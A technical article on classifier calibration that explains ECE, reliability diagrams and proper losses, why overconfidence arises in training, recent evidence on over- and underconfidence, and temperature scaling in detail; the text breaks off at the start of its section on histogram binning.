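# Calibrating classifiers with temperature scaling, histogram binning, label smoothing and focal loss

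## What calibrated probabilities are and why classifiers lack them

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as photographs into animal species or chest X-rays into healthy and diseased. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which learn the task from labelled examples. They pick a class for each input and also return a probability for every class. A classifier is calibrated when these probabilities match how often it is right. If it gives its answer a probability of 80 per cent on a thousand occasions, about eight hundred of those answers should be correct.

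Calibration matters wherever someone acts on a classifier's confidence as well as its answer. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of a self-driving car that should rely more on its other sensors when its obstruction-detection network has low confidence, and a diagnostic network that should pass low-confidence cases to a doctor. If a network assigns 99 per cent to nearly every answer, right or wrong, nobody can tell from its output which cases are doubtful.

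Engineers commonly use one of four remedies. Temperature scaling and histogram binning correct a trained network's outputs without changing the network. Temperature scaling divides all the raw scores by one fitted number, while histogram binning groups similar probabilities and replaces them with the frequency observed in each group. Label smoothing and focal loss instead change the training. Label smoothing replaces fully certain targets with slightly less certain ones, and focal loss reduces the weight of examples the network already classifies with confidence.

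### Logits, softmax and confidence

The last layer of a classifying network computes one raw score for each class, called a logit. Logits can be positive or negative and need not add up to anything in particular. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

where z_k is the logit of class k. Take three classes with logits (4, 2, 0). The exponentials are 54.60, 7.39 and 1, which add up to 62.99, so the probabilities come out at 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. The network predicts the first class, and its confidence, meaning the probability it gives to the class it predicts, is 0.867.

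Adding the same amount to all three logits doesn't change the probabilities, because the extra factor cancels in the division, but multiplying them by the same positive number does. Logits of (8, 4, 0) give 0.982, 0.018 and 0.0003, which is the same ranking as before with much more confidence. The overall size of the logits can therefore change a lot during training without changing any prediction.

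### Top-label, classwise and full calibration

The weakest of the usual definitions concerns only the predicted class. A classifier has top-label calibration if, for every value p between 0 and 1, the predictions it makes with confidence p are right a fraction p of the time. In symbols, with Ŷ for the predicted class, P̂ for its confidence and Y for the true class,

P(Y = Ŷ | P̂ = p) = p for all p.

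This definition allows overconfidence on one class to cancel underconfidence on another. Suppose a classifier answers "cat" with confidence 0.8 on 50 photographs and "dog" with confidence 0.8 on 50 others, and that 45 of the cat answers and 35 of the dog answers are right. The classifier is right on 80 of the 100 photographs, which matches its confidence, but someone who relies on its dog answers will find only 70% of them right.

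Classwise calibration addresses this gap by requiring the probability given to each class, predicted or not, to match that class's frequency. In the example with three logits, among inputs for which the network gives the third class a probability of 0.016, about 1.6 per cent should belong to that class. Full calibration is stricter because it conditions on the whole list of probabilities. Among inputs that receive (0.867, 0.117, 0.016), the three classes should occur in those proportions.

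Most papers nevertheless measure top-label calibration, largely for practical reasons. In their survey *Calibration of Neural Networks*, Vasilev and D'yakonov (2023) note that checking classwise calibration on ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, means reading 1,000 diagrams. Full calibration is even harder to verify because a test set rarely contains many inputs with nearly the same list of 1,000 probabilities.

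### Reliability diagrams and a worked calibration error

Measuring even top-label calibration requires an approximation, because almost no two predictions share exactly the same confidence. The usual method groups predictions into bins, such as those with confidence between 0.9 and 1.0, and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct answers. A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence for each bin. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. Points below it mean that the model is right less often than its confidence implies (overconfidence), and points above it mean that the model is right more often (underconfidence). Guo and colleagues warn that the diagram does not show how many predictions are in each bin, so a large gap may come from only a few predictions.

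The top-label calibration error, or ECE (for "expected calibration error"), does take the numbers into account. It averages the gaps and weights each by the size of its bin:

ECE = Σ_m (n_m / n) · |accuracy_m − confidence_m|

where n_m is the number of predictions in bin m and n is the total. Suppose a classifier makes 100 predictions, 60 with confidence 0.95 and 40 with confidence 0.65. Of the first group 51 are right, an accuracy of 0.85 and a gap of 0.10. Of the second group 26 are right, an accuracy of 0.65 and no gap at all. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06. Because the formula takes absolute values, the 0.06 does not reveal the direction of the error; for that one has to go back to the diagram. Classwise ECE repeats the calculation for each class in turn, treating it as a yes-or-no question, and averages over the classes.

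The choice of bins can change the ECE substantially. If 32 of the 40 less confident predictions in the example were right, that group would be underconfident by 0.15, and the ECE would rise to 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.12. But if all 100 predictions were in one bin, the average confidence and the accuracy would both be 0.83, so the ECE would be zero. The wide bin hides the errors because the overconfidence of one group cancels the underconfidence of the other. Bins that are too narrow can make calibrated predictions look miscalibrated. A perfectly calibrated prediction of 0.65, alone in its bin, has a gap of 0.35 when it is right and 0.65 when it is wrong, which averages to 0.455.

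*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) showed that this second bias is also smaller for more accurate models. In a set of image networks that varied in size and training, changing only the number of bins could make ECE appear to rise or fall with classification error. Small differences in ECE between studies that use different binning therefore deserve little trust. ECE also tends to make correction methods that use binning look better than they are.

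### Why low calibration error alone is worth little

Two other measures need no bins. Log loss, also called cross-entropy or negative log-likelihood, is minus the logarithm of the probability the classifier gives the true class. For the logits (4, 2, 0) it is 0.143 if the first class is true and 2.143 if the second is. The Brier score is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the outcome, with the true class counted as 1 and the others as 0. For the same logits it is 0.032 if the first class is true and 1.53 if the second is. Log loss has no upper limit, so one confident mistake can outweigh many good predictions, whereas the Brier score never exceeds 2.

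Both are proper losses, meaning their expected value is lowest when the prediction equals the true probabilities. If an event has a 70 per cent chance, a forecast of 0.7 has an expected log loss of 0.611, compared with 0.765 for a forecast of 0.9 and 0.693 for a forecast of 0.5. Absolute error lacks this property. For the same event, its expected value is lowest at a forecast of 1, so minimising it leads to exaggerated forecasts.

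The expected value of a proper loss is the sum of a calibration error and a refinement error. Let C be the frequency with which each class occurs among inputs that receive a given prediction. The calibration error is the average distance between the prediction and C. The refinement error is the loss that would remain if the classifier reported C instead, and it reflects how poorly the outputs separate cases from one another. For the Brier score, the distance is the squared distance; for log loss, it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

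Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) proved in *Rethinking Early Stopping* that the refinement error is the lowest loss that any function of the classifier's outputs can achieve, and that the calibration error is how much the best such function reduces the loss. A correction after training can therefore remove the calibration error but not the refinement error, because no function of the outputs can distinguish cases that received the same output.

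The 100 predictions from the ECE example illustrate the split. We treat "the answer is right" as a yes-or-no event and score each confidence by its squared error, which is half the two-class Brier score. We can then compare the stated confidences with a corrected version, in which 0.95 becomes 0.85, and with a constant forecast of 0.77, the base rate of right answers.

| Forecast | Calibration error | Refinement error | Total |
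|---|---|---|---|
| Confidences as stated (0.95 and 0.65) | 0.0060 | 0.1675 | 0.1735 |
| Corrected confidences (0.85 and 0.65) | 0 | 0.1675 | 0.1675 |
| Constant 0.77 | 0 | 0.1771 | 0.1771 |

The constant forecast is perfectly calibrated but has the highest loss of the three, higher even than the overconfident original, because it no longer separates the safer answers from the riskier ones. A screening tool that gave every patient the district's disease rate as their risk would likewise be calibrated but could not distinguish high-risk patients from low-risk ones. For this reason *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of correction methods, ranks them by how much they improve a proper loss and reports ECE only as a diagnostic.

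Minderer and colleagues found a milder form of the same trade-off in practice. They compared two image networks, one with a classification error lower by 0.08 and the other with an ECE lower by 0.009. The user could set aside a doubtful prediction for a fixed penalty. At every abstention rate up to 70 per cent, the more accurate network incurred a lower overall penalty. This result depends on the penalties they assumed and on the small calibration gap between the networks.

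### How training on log loss produces overconfidence

Neural networks usually learn by minimising log loss on their training examples. Because log loss is proper, it guarantees calibrated probabilities, but only at the minimum of the loss and with unlimited data. A large network trained on a finite set of examples behaves quite differently.

Suppose a network gives logits (4, 2, 0) to 100 training images, and the first class is correct for all of them. Every prediction is right, but the average log loss is still 0.143, and the network can lower it by scaling up the logits. Doubling them reduces the loss to 0.018, and tripling them reduces it to 0.0025. The loss approaches zero only as the logits grow without limit. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) states the general result that when it is possible to classify every training example correctly, no finite weights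 minimize the log loss, and driving it toward zero requires the norm of the weights (their overall size) to grow toward infinity.

Suppose the network outputs the same logits for 100 new images, of which 85 belong to the first class and 15 to the second. With confidence at 0.867 and accuracy at 0.85, the network is close to calibrated, and its average log loss is 0.443. Doubling the logits, which lowered the loss in training, now raises it to 0.618, because confidence rises to 0.982 while accuracy stays at 0.85. Mistakes keep logits from growing too large, since the loss on each mistake increases with confidence, but a training set that the network has fitted completely contains no mistakes.

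On the training data, a confidence near 1 is accurate because the network classifies 100 per cent of the examples correctly. According to Berta and colleagues, the training set typically becomes well separated, high confidence keeps the network calibrated on it, and overconfidence appears only when accuracy drops on unseen data.

### The evidence of 2017 and 2020

In 2005, Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana found that neural networks typically gave well-calibrated probabilities on yes-or-no tasks. A 2017 paper by Guo and colleagues brought poor calibration to wide attention. It compared LeNet, an older five-layer network, with a 110-layer ResNet, a type of deep image network then in common use. Both were tested on CIFAR-100, a collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in 100 classes. LeNet's average confidence closely matched its accuracy. The ResNet was more accurate, but its average confidence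 was well above its accuracy.

They then varied one factor at a time. Making a ResNet deeper, with 64 filters per layer, lowered its classification error but raised its ECE substantially. Making it wider at a fixed depth of 14 layers did the same. Batch normalization, which rescales the signals inside a network to make training easier, slightly improved a six-layer network's accuracy but worsened its calibration, and this held at both high and low learning rates. Strengthening weight decay, a penalty on large weights, kept improving the 110-layer ResNet's calibration well past the point of best accuracy.

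Weight decay had been going out of fashion, partly because batch normalization seemed to make it unnecessary, so the training practices that gave the best accuracy also removed a constraint on the size of the logits. Guo and colleagues did not claim to have shown causes, but the pattern matches what the mechanism predicts, because more capacity makes it easier to fit the training set completely and less weight decay lets the logits grow larger.

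In one of their training runs on CIFAR-100, the network became more accurate while its calibration got worse. The network was again a 110-layer ResNet, and the researchers cut its learning rate tenfold at epoch 250 (an epoch is one pass through the training data). Test error and test log loss both fell immediately. Log loss then rose for the rest of training, the usual sign of overfitting, while test error kept falling, from 29 to 27 per cent. Anyone choosing when to stop training by accuracy would have kept the later, less calibrated network.

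This can happen because the loss is the sum of calibration error and refinement error, so it rises when calibration error grows faster than refinement error falls. Berta and colleagues later estimated the two errors separately while training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, a related dataset with ten classes, and found that they reached their minimums at different epochs. Stopping at the lowest validation log loss was a compromise that minimized neither error.

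To find the source of the extra loss, Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*, trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 and tracked correctly and incorrectly classified images separately. They trained for 350 epochs and cut the learning rate tenfold after epoch 150 and again after epoch 250. Training loss fell for both groups, but test loss and expected calibration error rose markedly after epoch 150. The whole rise in test loss came from misclassified images, while the loss on correctly classified ones kept falling. Over the same period, the predicted probabilities became more concentrated on a single class for both groups, so confidence rose for wrong predictions as well as right ones.

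Any general growth of the logits produces this pattern, so the pattern doesn't show that something special happens to difficult images. In the three-class example, doubling the logits cuts the loss on a right answer from 0.143 to 0.018 and raises the loss on a wrong one from 2.14 to 4.02. Mukhoti and colleagues similarly named the growth of the weights as one of the main causes of miscalibration and suggested that it may explain why weight decay helps.

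The resulting calibration errors were large on harder tasks. Vasilev and D'yakonov measured networks that Mukhoti and colleagues had trained on ordinary log loss. On CIFAR-100, the ECE was 0.209 for a DenseNet-121, 0.198 for a ResNet-110 and 0.181 for a ResNet-50. On CIFAR-10, the same three designs had ECEs between 0.043 and 0.047. Part of this difference arises because a network that is certain of every prediction has an ECE equal to its error rate, so overconfidence can produce only a small ECE on a task where the network seldom errs.

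### Are newer image models still overconfident?

In 2021, Minderer and colleagues tested 180 image models from 16 families and found that several of the most accurate families were well calibrated on ImageNet without any correction. This contradicted a supposed trend, based on the earlier finding, that calibration worsens as accuracy improves. The well-calibrated families included the Vision Transformer (ViT), which processes images with an architecture first designed for language, and MLP-Mixer, which does not use the convolutions (small filters sliding across the image) that ResNets use.

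They also checked whether model size or the amount of pretraining explained the differences between families. Larger models within a family tended to be more accurate but somewhat worse calibrated, and changing a model's size did not give it the better trade-off between accuracy and calibration seen in another family. The amount of pretraining, the initial training on a large general dataset before the task at hand, had no consistent effect. When they increased one ResNet-based model's pretraining set from 1.3 million images to 12.8 million and then to 300 million, its ECE after temperature scaling was 0.0185, 0.0182 and 0.0185. Since neither factor fully explained the differences, they suspected the architecture.

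*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three newer models, ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA, with ViT, ResNet and the transformer Swin. On ImageNet, the three newer models were underconfident, meaning they were right more often than their probabilities implied. ConvNeXt had an accuracy of 86.2 per cent and an ECE of 0.094, compared with 81.8 per cent and 0.038 for ViT. Temperature scaling reduced the ECE to 0.016 for ConvNeXt and 0.021 for ViT, so most of ConvNeXt's calibration error came from its overall confidence being too low.

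Hekler and colleagues present this as contradicting Minderer and colleagues, and it does contradict the earlier trend, since accuracy and calibration no longer improve together. The measurements agree fairly well. Both studies found ViT well calibrated, and the disagreement comes from models that the earlier study did not include. Architecture looks like a weaker explanation after the second study, because ConvNeXt, which is built on convolutions, and BEiT, which is a transformer, both err in the same direction.

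Hekler and colleagues did not determine the cause. They listed design, pretraining data, data augmentation (training on altered copies of images) and regularisation as possible causes, whose effects only controlled training runs could separate. One of their results points toward training, because the inverse relation between accuracy and calibration disappeared when they fine-tuned ImageNet-trained networks on four sets of medical images. On those tasks, the old and new convolutional networks were more accurate and better calibrated than the transformers.

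In a larger comparison, *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) found that pretraining does improve calibration. They trained 420 classifiers on eight tasks, from wildlife photographs to mammograms. Those that started from foundation models, large networks pretrained for general use, were consistently better calibrated than those trained from scratch, and a further test indicated that the gain came from pretraining rather than model size. This need not conflict with Minderer and colleagues' finding that calibration changed little between 1.3 million and 300 million pretraining images, since they compared different amounts of pretraining and not pretraining with none.

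Berta and colleagues suggest that calibration depends mainly on how often a network is trained on the same examples. Models that pass once through a very large dataset are unlikely to overfit it and often come out roughly calibrated. Repeated passes over a small dataset bring back miscalibration. Most people use such repeated passes when they fine-tune a model for a particular task, including when they instruction-tune language models.

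In results from 2026, some classifiers are overconfident and others are underconfident. Some of the underconfident ones use architectures that were once standard examples of overconfidence. In *Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty and Entropy-Thresholded Selective Prediction* (2026), a ResNet-50 and a ViT sorting brain scans were both mildly underconfident, with ECEs of about 0.07. The best temperature averaged 0.62. A fitted temperature below 1 means that the original confidences were too low, because dividing by a number below 1 enlarges the logits. For the logits (4, 2, 0), a temperature of 0.62 would raise the confidence from 0.867 to 0.960. In *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (2026), a ResNet and a DenseNet reading chest X-rays needed temperatures between 0.75 and 0.82 on validation data from the same source as their training data.

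*ADS-C* (2026) reports the old pattern of overconfidence instead. Its classifiers trained from scratch on the CIFAR collections put almost all their probability on one class. Pretraining evidently did not prevent overconfidence in a ResNet-50 that was pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned on a 200-class task. Its top probability was 0.9996, which is overconfident unless the network is wrong only about four times in ten thousand.

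Both errors can occur in a single model. CLIP and SigLIP are models that learn to match images with text. Prompt tuning adapts them to a task by adjusting a short learned input while leaving the model itself unchanged. *M-PFT* (2026) found that after this tuning, they were underconfident on the classes used in the tuning and overconfident on new ones. Models can also be overconfident when the input is poor. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested 16 pretrained encoders for satellite images and found that under the heaviest simulated cloud, average accuracy fell to 0.15 and the models remained overconfident.

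The mechanism behind the 2017 findings still causes overconfidence, but only when training lets a network fit its examples completely and keep enlarging the logits. Strong regularisation, varied data or a single training pass can stop that growth early, or so early that the network ends up underconfident. A model's year and architecture are therefore poor guides to whether it is overconfident or underconfident. Finding out requires a reliability diagram on labelled data held out from training. The choice of remedy depends on the result, because one that can only lower confidence would worsen the calibration of ConvNeXt on ImageNet or the brain-scan classifiers.

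## Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling divides all of a trained classifier's logits by one positive number, the temperature T. Predictions become less confident when T is above 1 and more confident when it is below 1, so the method can correct both the overconfident networks of 2017 and newer underconfident ones such as ConvNeXt.

### Fitting and applying the temperature

Fitting begins with a frozen network, whose weights no longer change. The engineer runs it on a calibration set, meaning labelled data held out from training, and records the logits and the true class of each example. A search then finds the T that gives the lowest average log loss on these examples, with probabilities computed as

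p_k = exp(z_k / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T).

The engineer then divides the logits of every new input by this T before applying the softmax. Guo and colleagues implemented this as a multiplication by 1/T. They note that the calibration set can be the validation data already used to choose training settings.

Suppose the calibration set contains 100 images and the network gives all of them the logits (4, 2, 0). Of these images, 67 belong to the first class, 24 to the second and 9 to the third, so the network's confidence is 0.867 but its accuracy is 0.67. The average log loss is 0.983 at T = 1, 0.828 at T = 2 and 0.855 at T = 3, and it is lowest at T = 1.98. Rounding T to 2 and dividing the logits by it gives (2, 1, 0). Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, so the probabilities become 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. A real calibration set contains thousands of different lists of logits, and temperature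 scaling fits a single T to all of them.

Training has already minimised log loss, but minimising it again helps because a single number fitted to fresh data is unlikely to overfit, as Mattei and Loureiro (2026) note in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*. They add that studies of logistic regression with many input variables suggest overconfidence is more complex, because calibration there does not simply worsen as the number of parameters grows.

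### How the probabilities change

Dividing the logits by T divides every log-odds between two classes by T as well:

ln(p_i / p_j) = (z_i − z_j) / T.

Setting T = 2 takes the square root of the odds between any two classes. In the example, the odds of the first class against the second fall from 7.39 to 2.72, and against the third from 54.6 to 7.39. The order of the classes stays the same, so accuracy does not change.

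Entropy, defined as −Σ p_k ln p_k, measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. In the example it rises from 0.441 at T = 1 to 0.832 at T = 2, and its maximum for three classes is ln 3, or 1.099. Mattei and Loureiro give a short proof that entropy never falls as T rises. Its derivative with respect to 1/T is −1/T times the variance of the logits, weighted by their current probabilities, and a variance cannot be negative. As T approaches infinity, the distribution approaches the uniform one, which gives each of K classes probability 1/K. As T approaches zero, all the probability moves to the top class.

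These results hold for each input separately. With more than two classes, temperature scaling can change which of two inputs has the higher confidence. For example, one input has probabilities (0.60, 0.20, 0.20) and another has (0.58, 0.41, 0.01). At T = 2, their confidences become 0.464 and 0.507, so the second input has the higher confidence. Someone who sends the least confident cases to a human reviewer may therefore select different cases after scaling.

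Mattei and Loureiro also warn that raising the temperature may not make the average predicted probabilities of the classes more even. Suppose a two-class network gives the first class a probability of 0.01 on one input and 0.75 on two others. The average probability for that class is 0.503 at T = 1 but 0.453 at T = 2, which is further from an even split.

### Working from probabilities

The method does not need the logits. The logarithm of each probability differs from its logit by an amount that is the same for every class, and the softmax cancels that amount. Temperature scaling is therefore equivalent to raising each probability to the power 1/T and dividing by the new sum:

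p_k(T) = p_k^(1/T) / Σ_j p_j^(1/T).

For T = 2 this means taking square roots. The square roots of 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016 are about 0.931, 0.343 and 0.126, and dividing each by their sum gives 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 again. This form also works for models that have no logits, such as random forests, and for services that return only probabilities. Software has to handle probabilities rounded to zero, since their logarithms are infinite. *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) sets a floor of about −90 on the logarithms.

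In two-class tasks, a user can fit T even when the probabilities are hidden. Plaud, Saillenfest and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries*, assume that the user can ask once per labelled example whether its hidden probability exceeds a chosen threshold. Log loss can be written as a weighted sum of penalties, one for every threshold between 0 and 1, and each penalty depends only on the true class and whether the probability exceeds that threshold. One randomly chosen threshold per example therefore gives an unbiased estimate of the log loss at any given T.

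However, minimising that estimate directly fails. On any finite sample, the estimate approaches zero as T grows, while the true loss approaches ln 2, so minimising the estimate would push T ever higher. Plaud and colleagues therefore built an objective for fitting T whose expected value matches the usual objective. The missing information makes it noisier, and the extra noise can be large for log loss when the classifier often makes confident mistakes.

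### Two properties that single out temperature scaling

Mattei and Loureiro describe a geometric property that distinguishes temperature scaling from other corrections that make a distribution less certain. Of all distributions with a given entropy, the one closest to the original, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the original at some temperature, provided that the original has a single top class and gives no class a probability of zero. For example, of all three-class distributions with an entropy of 0.832, (0.665, 0.245, 0.090) is the closest to (0.867, 0.117, 0.016).

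Versions of this theorem date back to at least 1978. The theorem supports the way temperature scaling redistributes probability once the desired entropy is known, but it gives no reason to think that the same T produces the right entropy for every input.

The other property, proved by Mattei and Loureiro, is that temperature scaling is the only linear correction that preserves the predicted class for every possible list of logits z. A linear correction replaces z with Wz + b, where W is a matrix and b a list of constants. The proof applies the requirement to simple cases. If all the logits are zero, every class ties for first place, and the tie remains only if all the entries of b are equal. Similar cases show that W can only multiply every logit by the same positive number and add a shared amount to all of them. The softmax cancels the shared amount, which leaves only the temperature.

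Linear corrections that are more flexible than temperature scaling, such as vector and matrix scaling, can change some predictions. These changes can fix errors, but they also risk making a very accurate classifier less accurate. A correction more flexible than temperature scaling must be nonlinear to preserve every prediction.

### Finding the minimum

The average log loss on the calibration set is convex in 1/T, so a search can't get stuck in a local minimum that isn't global. Its second derivative with respect to 1/T is the same variance of the logits that appears in the entropy formula, averaged over the calibration examples, which is never negative. The loss is not convex in T, because it levels off towards ln K at high temperatures, but it still has only one minimum.

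The derivative of the loss with respect to 1/T is the mean, over all examples, of the average logit under the current probabilities minus the logit of the true class. It is zero at the best T, where the two terms have equal means. In the example with 100 images, the average logit under the network's probabilities is 3.70 at T = 1, while the true classes have an average logit of 3.16. The difference is positive, so 1/T has to decrease. At T = 1.98 both averages are 3.16.

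Mattei and Loureiro call this moment matching, and they also express it in terms of the loss. At the best T, the actual log loss equals the log loss expected if the classifier's probabilities were true. In the example, the expected loss is 0.441 at T = 1 and the actual loss is 0.983. At T = 1.98, both are 0.828.

The search is fast, taking Guo and colleagues about ten iterations and a fraction of a second. Bisection, which repeatedly halves an interval known to contain the best value, also works. A careless implementation may not converge properly, as Berta and colleagues found with the code released by Guo and colleagues. Across 1,365 multiclass experiments on tabular data, that code raised the average log loss by 0.028, while Berta and colleagues' version lowered it by 0.015. Guo and colleagues have since fixed the fault, but it may have affected earlier comparisons that used their code.

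### Calibration sets without errors

If the classifier gets every calibration example right, lowering T always reduces the loss, just as growing logits always reduce the training loss of a network that has fitted its data completely. The best T is then zero, which would give every future prediction a probability of 1. Even a classifier with a true error rate of 1 per cent has a 37 per cent chance of making no errors on 100 calibration examples.

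T is also poorly determined when only a few of the examples used to fit it are misclassified. Suppose the logits are (4, 2, 0) for each of 100 examples, and every misclassified example belongs to the second class. The fitted T is 0.43 with one error, 0.51 with two and 0.57 with three.

Requiring T to be at least 1 prevents the collapse, but it also prevents any correction of underconfidence, so it would not have helped the brain-scan classifiers whose best temperature averaged 0.62. Another remedy is Laplace smoothing, which adds a small amount to every class so that no probability reaches zero. Berta and colleagues included a form of it in their software. In 2,184 two-class experiments, their version lowered log loss by 0.0167 on average with smoothing and 0.0142 without it.

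Ensemble temperature scaling takes a weighted average of the outputs of several simple corrections and fits the weights together with T. In *CalArena*, Berta and colleagues describe it as a regularised form of temperature scaling that helps most when the calibration set is small.

### Log loss, ECE or average confidence?

Log loss is the usual criterion for choosing T. Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues (2023), in *Expectation consistency for calibration of neural networks*, instead choose the T at which average confidence on the calibration set equals accuracy. Average confidence falls steadily from 1 towards 1/K as T rises, so exactly one T satisfies the condition whenever accuracy lies between those limits. Another option is to search for the T with the lowest ECE.

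The three criteria can disagree. One example is a two-class version of the earlier classifier, which had an accuracy of 0.85 on its 60 predictions with confidence 0.95 and an accuracy of 0.80 on its 40 predictions with confidence 0.65.

| Criterion | Fitted T | Confidence in the two groups | Log loss | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence equals accuracy | 1.00 | 0.95 and 0.65 | 0.518 | 0.120 |
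| Lowest log loss | 1.49 | 0.88 and 0.60 | 0.492 | 0.096 |
| Lowest ECE | 1.70 | 0.85 and 0.59 | 0.494 | 0.084 |

Matching the averages leaves T at 1 here, because both are already 0.83. With a single wide bin, minimising ECE would also give T = 1. Minimising log loss raises T, because log loss heavily penalises the confident mistakes in the first group. None of these criteria can calibrate both groups, because a single temperature cannot lower some confidences while raising others.

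On real networks, log loss and average matching give similar results. Clarté and colleagues compared them on eight image networks. The largest difference in T was for VGG19 on CIFAR-100, where log loss gave 2.14 and matching gave 2.28. Matching produced an equal or lower ECE on all eight, by at most 0.005, and the Brier scores were almost identical. For the network on which they plotted ECE against T, neither method came close to the lowest possible ECE. Clarté and colleagues did not treat this as a failure, because ECE is not a proper loss.

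They found larger differences with logistic regression on artificial data, where they controlled how the true probability of a class depended on the input. The two methods nearly agreed when this probability followed the logistic curve that the classifier assumes, but their temperatures could differ by about 30 per cent when it jumped in steps from 0 to 0.5 to 1. Matching gave the lower ECE in every artificial setting they tested. They argue that fitting by log loss assumes a softmax generated the labels, so it does worse when that assumption is wrong. Since the advantage of matching almost disappears on real networks, log loss remains a sensible default.

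### Origins in Cox and Platt

The word "temperature" comes from statistical physics, where the same formula gives the probability that a system is in a state with energy −z_k at temperature T. According to Mattei and Loureiro, the first use of the idea for calibration seems to be in a 1958 paper by the statistician David Cox. He multiplied the log-odds of a set of yes-or-no forecasts by a coefficient, which corresponds to 1/T, and tested whether its best value was 1. A value above 1 meant that the forecasts varied too little, and one between 0 and 1 that they varied too much. Medical researchers still use versions of the test to check models that predict patients' risks.

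In 1999 John Platt developed a method for converting the scores of support vector machines, a type of classifier, into probabilities. Platt scaling maps a score z to the probability 1 / (1 + exp(−(az + b))), with a and b fitted to labelled data. The constant b shifts all the log-odds by the same amount, so it can change which class is more probable.

Guo and colleagues presented temperature scaling in 2017 as the simplest extension of Platt's method to many classes, with one scale factor and no shift. They wrote that they knew of no earlier use of it for calibrating probabilities. Cox had used the scale factor in a test in 1958, but to assess forecasts rather than correct them.

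### When one temperature is enough

Dropping Platt's constant b is harmless only under certain conditions. Berta and colleagues worked them out for a two-class problem in which the logits of each class follow a normal distribution. Let the positive class have mean m₁, variance v₁ and frequency π₁, and let the negative class have m₀, v₀ and π₀. By Bayes' rule, the true log-odds of an input with logit x are ax² + bx + c, where

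a = 1/(2v₀) − 1/(2v₁)

b = m₁/v₁ − m₀/v₀

c = ln(π₁/π₀) + ½ ln(v₀/v₁) + m₀²/(2v₀) − m₁²/(2v₁).

Temperature scaling can only produce log-odds of x/T, so it is exact only if a and c are both zero. For a to be zero, the classes must have equal variances. If they are also equally common, then for c to be zero their means must be equally far from zero, on opposite sides. With means of 2 and −2 and a variance of 8 in both classes, the true log-odds are x/2, so T = 2 is exact.

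If the variance of the negative class is reduced to 4, the true log-odds become x²/16 + 0.75x − 0.10. A logit of 4 should then be 3.9, so it is almost correct, but a logit of −4 should be −2.1. Any temperature that corrects the negative predictions will miscalibrate the positive ones.

Berta and colleagues saw no reason to expect these conditions to hold in practice, but ignoring them on real data made log loss only modestly worse. In their 2,184 two-class experiments, fitting 1/T alone lowered log loss by 0.0142 on average. Adding a constant increased the reduction to 0.0154, and adding the squared term as well increased it to 0.0181. With little calibration data, the three versions performed similarly. When Guo and colleagues fitted a separate scale factor for each class in image networks, the factors were nearly equal, so a single temperature worked almost as well.

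*On the Limitations of Temperature Scaling for Distributions with Overlaps* (Chidambaram and Ge, 2023) identifies a more serious problem when classes overlap, meaning that the same input could belong to either of two classes. Its theorem concerns networks that fit their training data completely and whose logits change little near each training example. In an overlapping region, such a network assigns high confidence to the class of the nearest training example. The theorem also assumes that the logits of all the other classes are close together, so the output doesn't show which of them is the second plausible class.

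If an input is equally likely to belong to two of 100 classes, a network may give one of the two a high logit and the other 99 classes the same low logit. At the best temperature for such inputs, the top class has a probability of 0.5 and each of the others has about 0.005. The average log loss is then 2.99, compared with 0.693 for the true probabilities. This gap grows with the number of classes. Chidambaram and Ge proved that it persists even if the temperature is chosen with full knowledge of the true probabilities.

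In this example top-label calibration is perfect, because the network's confidence is 0.5 and it is right half the time. The other probabilities are wrong, which matters most to someone who needs to know which alternatives are plausible. The theorem depends heavily on the assumption about the other logits. If a network gives the second plausible class a higher logit than the rest, as in (4, 2, 0), temperature scaling can use that information.

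The experiments in the same paper are weaker evidence than the theorem. In one, Chidambaram and Ge trained networks on artificial data with two overlapping classes and reported log losses of 3.73 and 4.30 after temperature scaling. An infinite temperature would give both classes a probability of 0.5 and a log loss of 0.693 on any two-class data, so the fitted temperatures must have been far from the best ones. The cause was probably the convergence fault that Berta and colleagues later reported, since Chidambaram and Ge followed the implementation by Guo and colleagues. The paper's CIFAR-100 results suggest the same problem. Even without added label noise, the log loss after temperature scaling was 5.50, whereas equal probabilities for all 100 classes would give 4.61.

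### Temperatures that depend on the input

One response to these limits is to vary the temperature by input. Mattei and Loureiro describe versions explored by Tomani and colleagues (2022) and Joy and colleagues (2023), in which a neural network computes a temperature for each input. The predicted class still cannot change, because the method divides each input's logits by a single positive number. The correction as a whole is no longer linear, so the theorem about linear corrections does not rule it out.

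A variable temperature can calibrate the two groups that a single T could not. A temperature of 1.70 lowers confidence from 0.95 to 0.85 in one group, and a temperature of 0.45 raises it from 0.65 to 0.80 in the other, so confidence matches accuracy in both. If the temperature depends on the input itself and not just on its logits, it can also separate cases that received identical outputs, and so may reduce refinement error, which no function of the outputs can do. However, the calibration set now has to determine many parameters instead of one, so overfitting becomes a risk again.

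Overlapping classes remain a problem even with a separate temperature for every input. If 99 classes have the same logit, they have the same probability at any temperature, so the second plausible class among them cannot be given a higher probability than the other 98. Correcting such an output requires changing the logits relative to one another, either with a more flexible correction or during training.

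## Histogram binning

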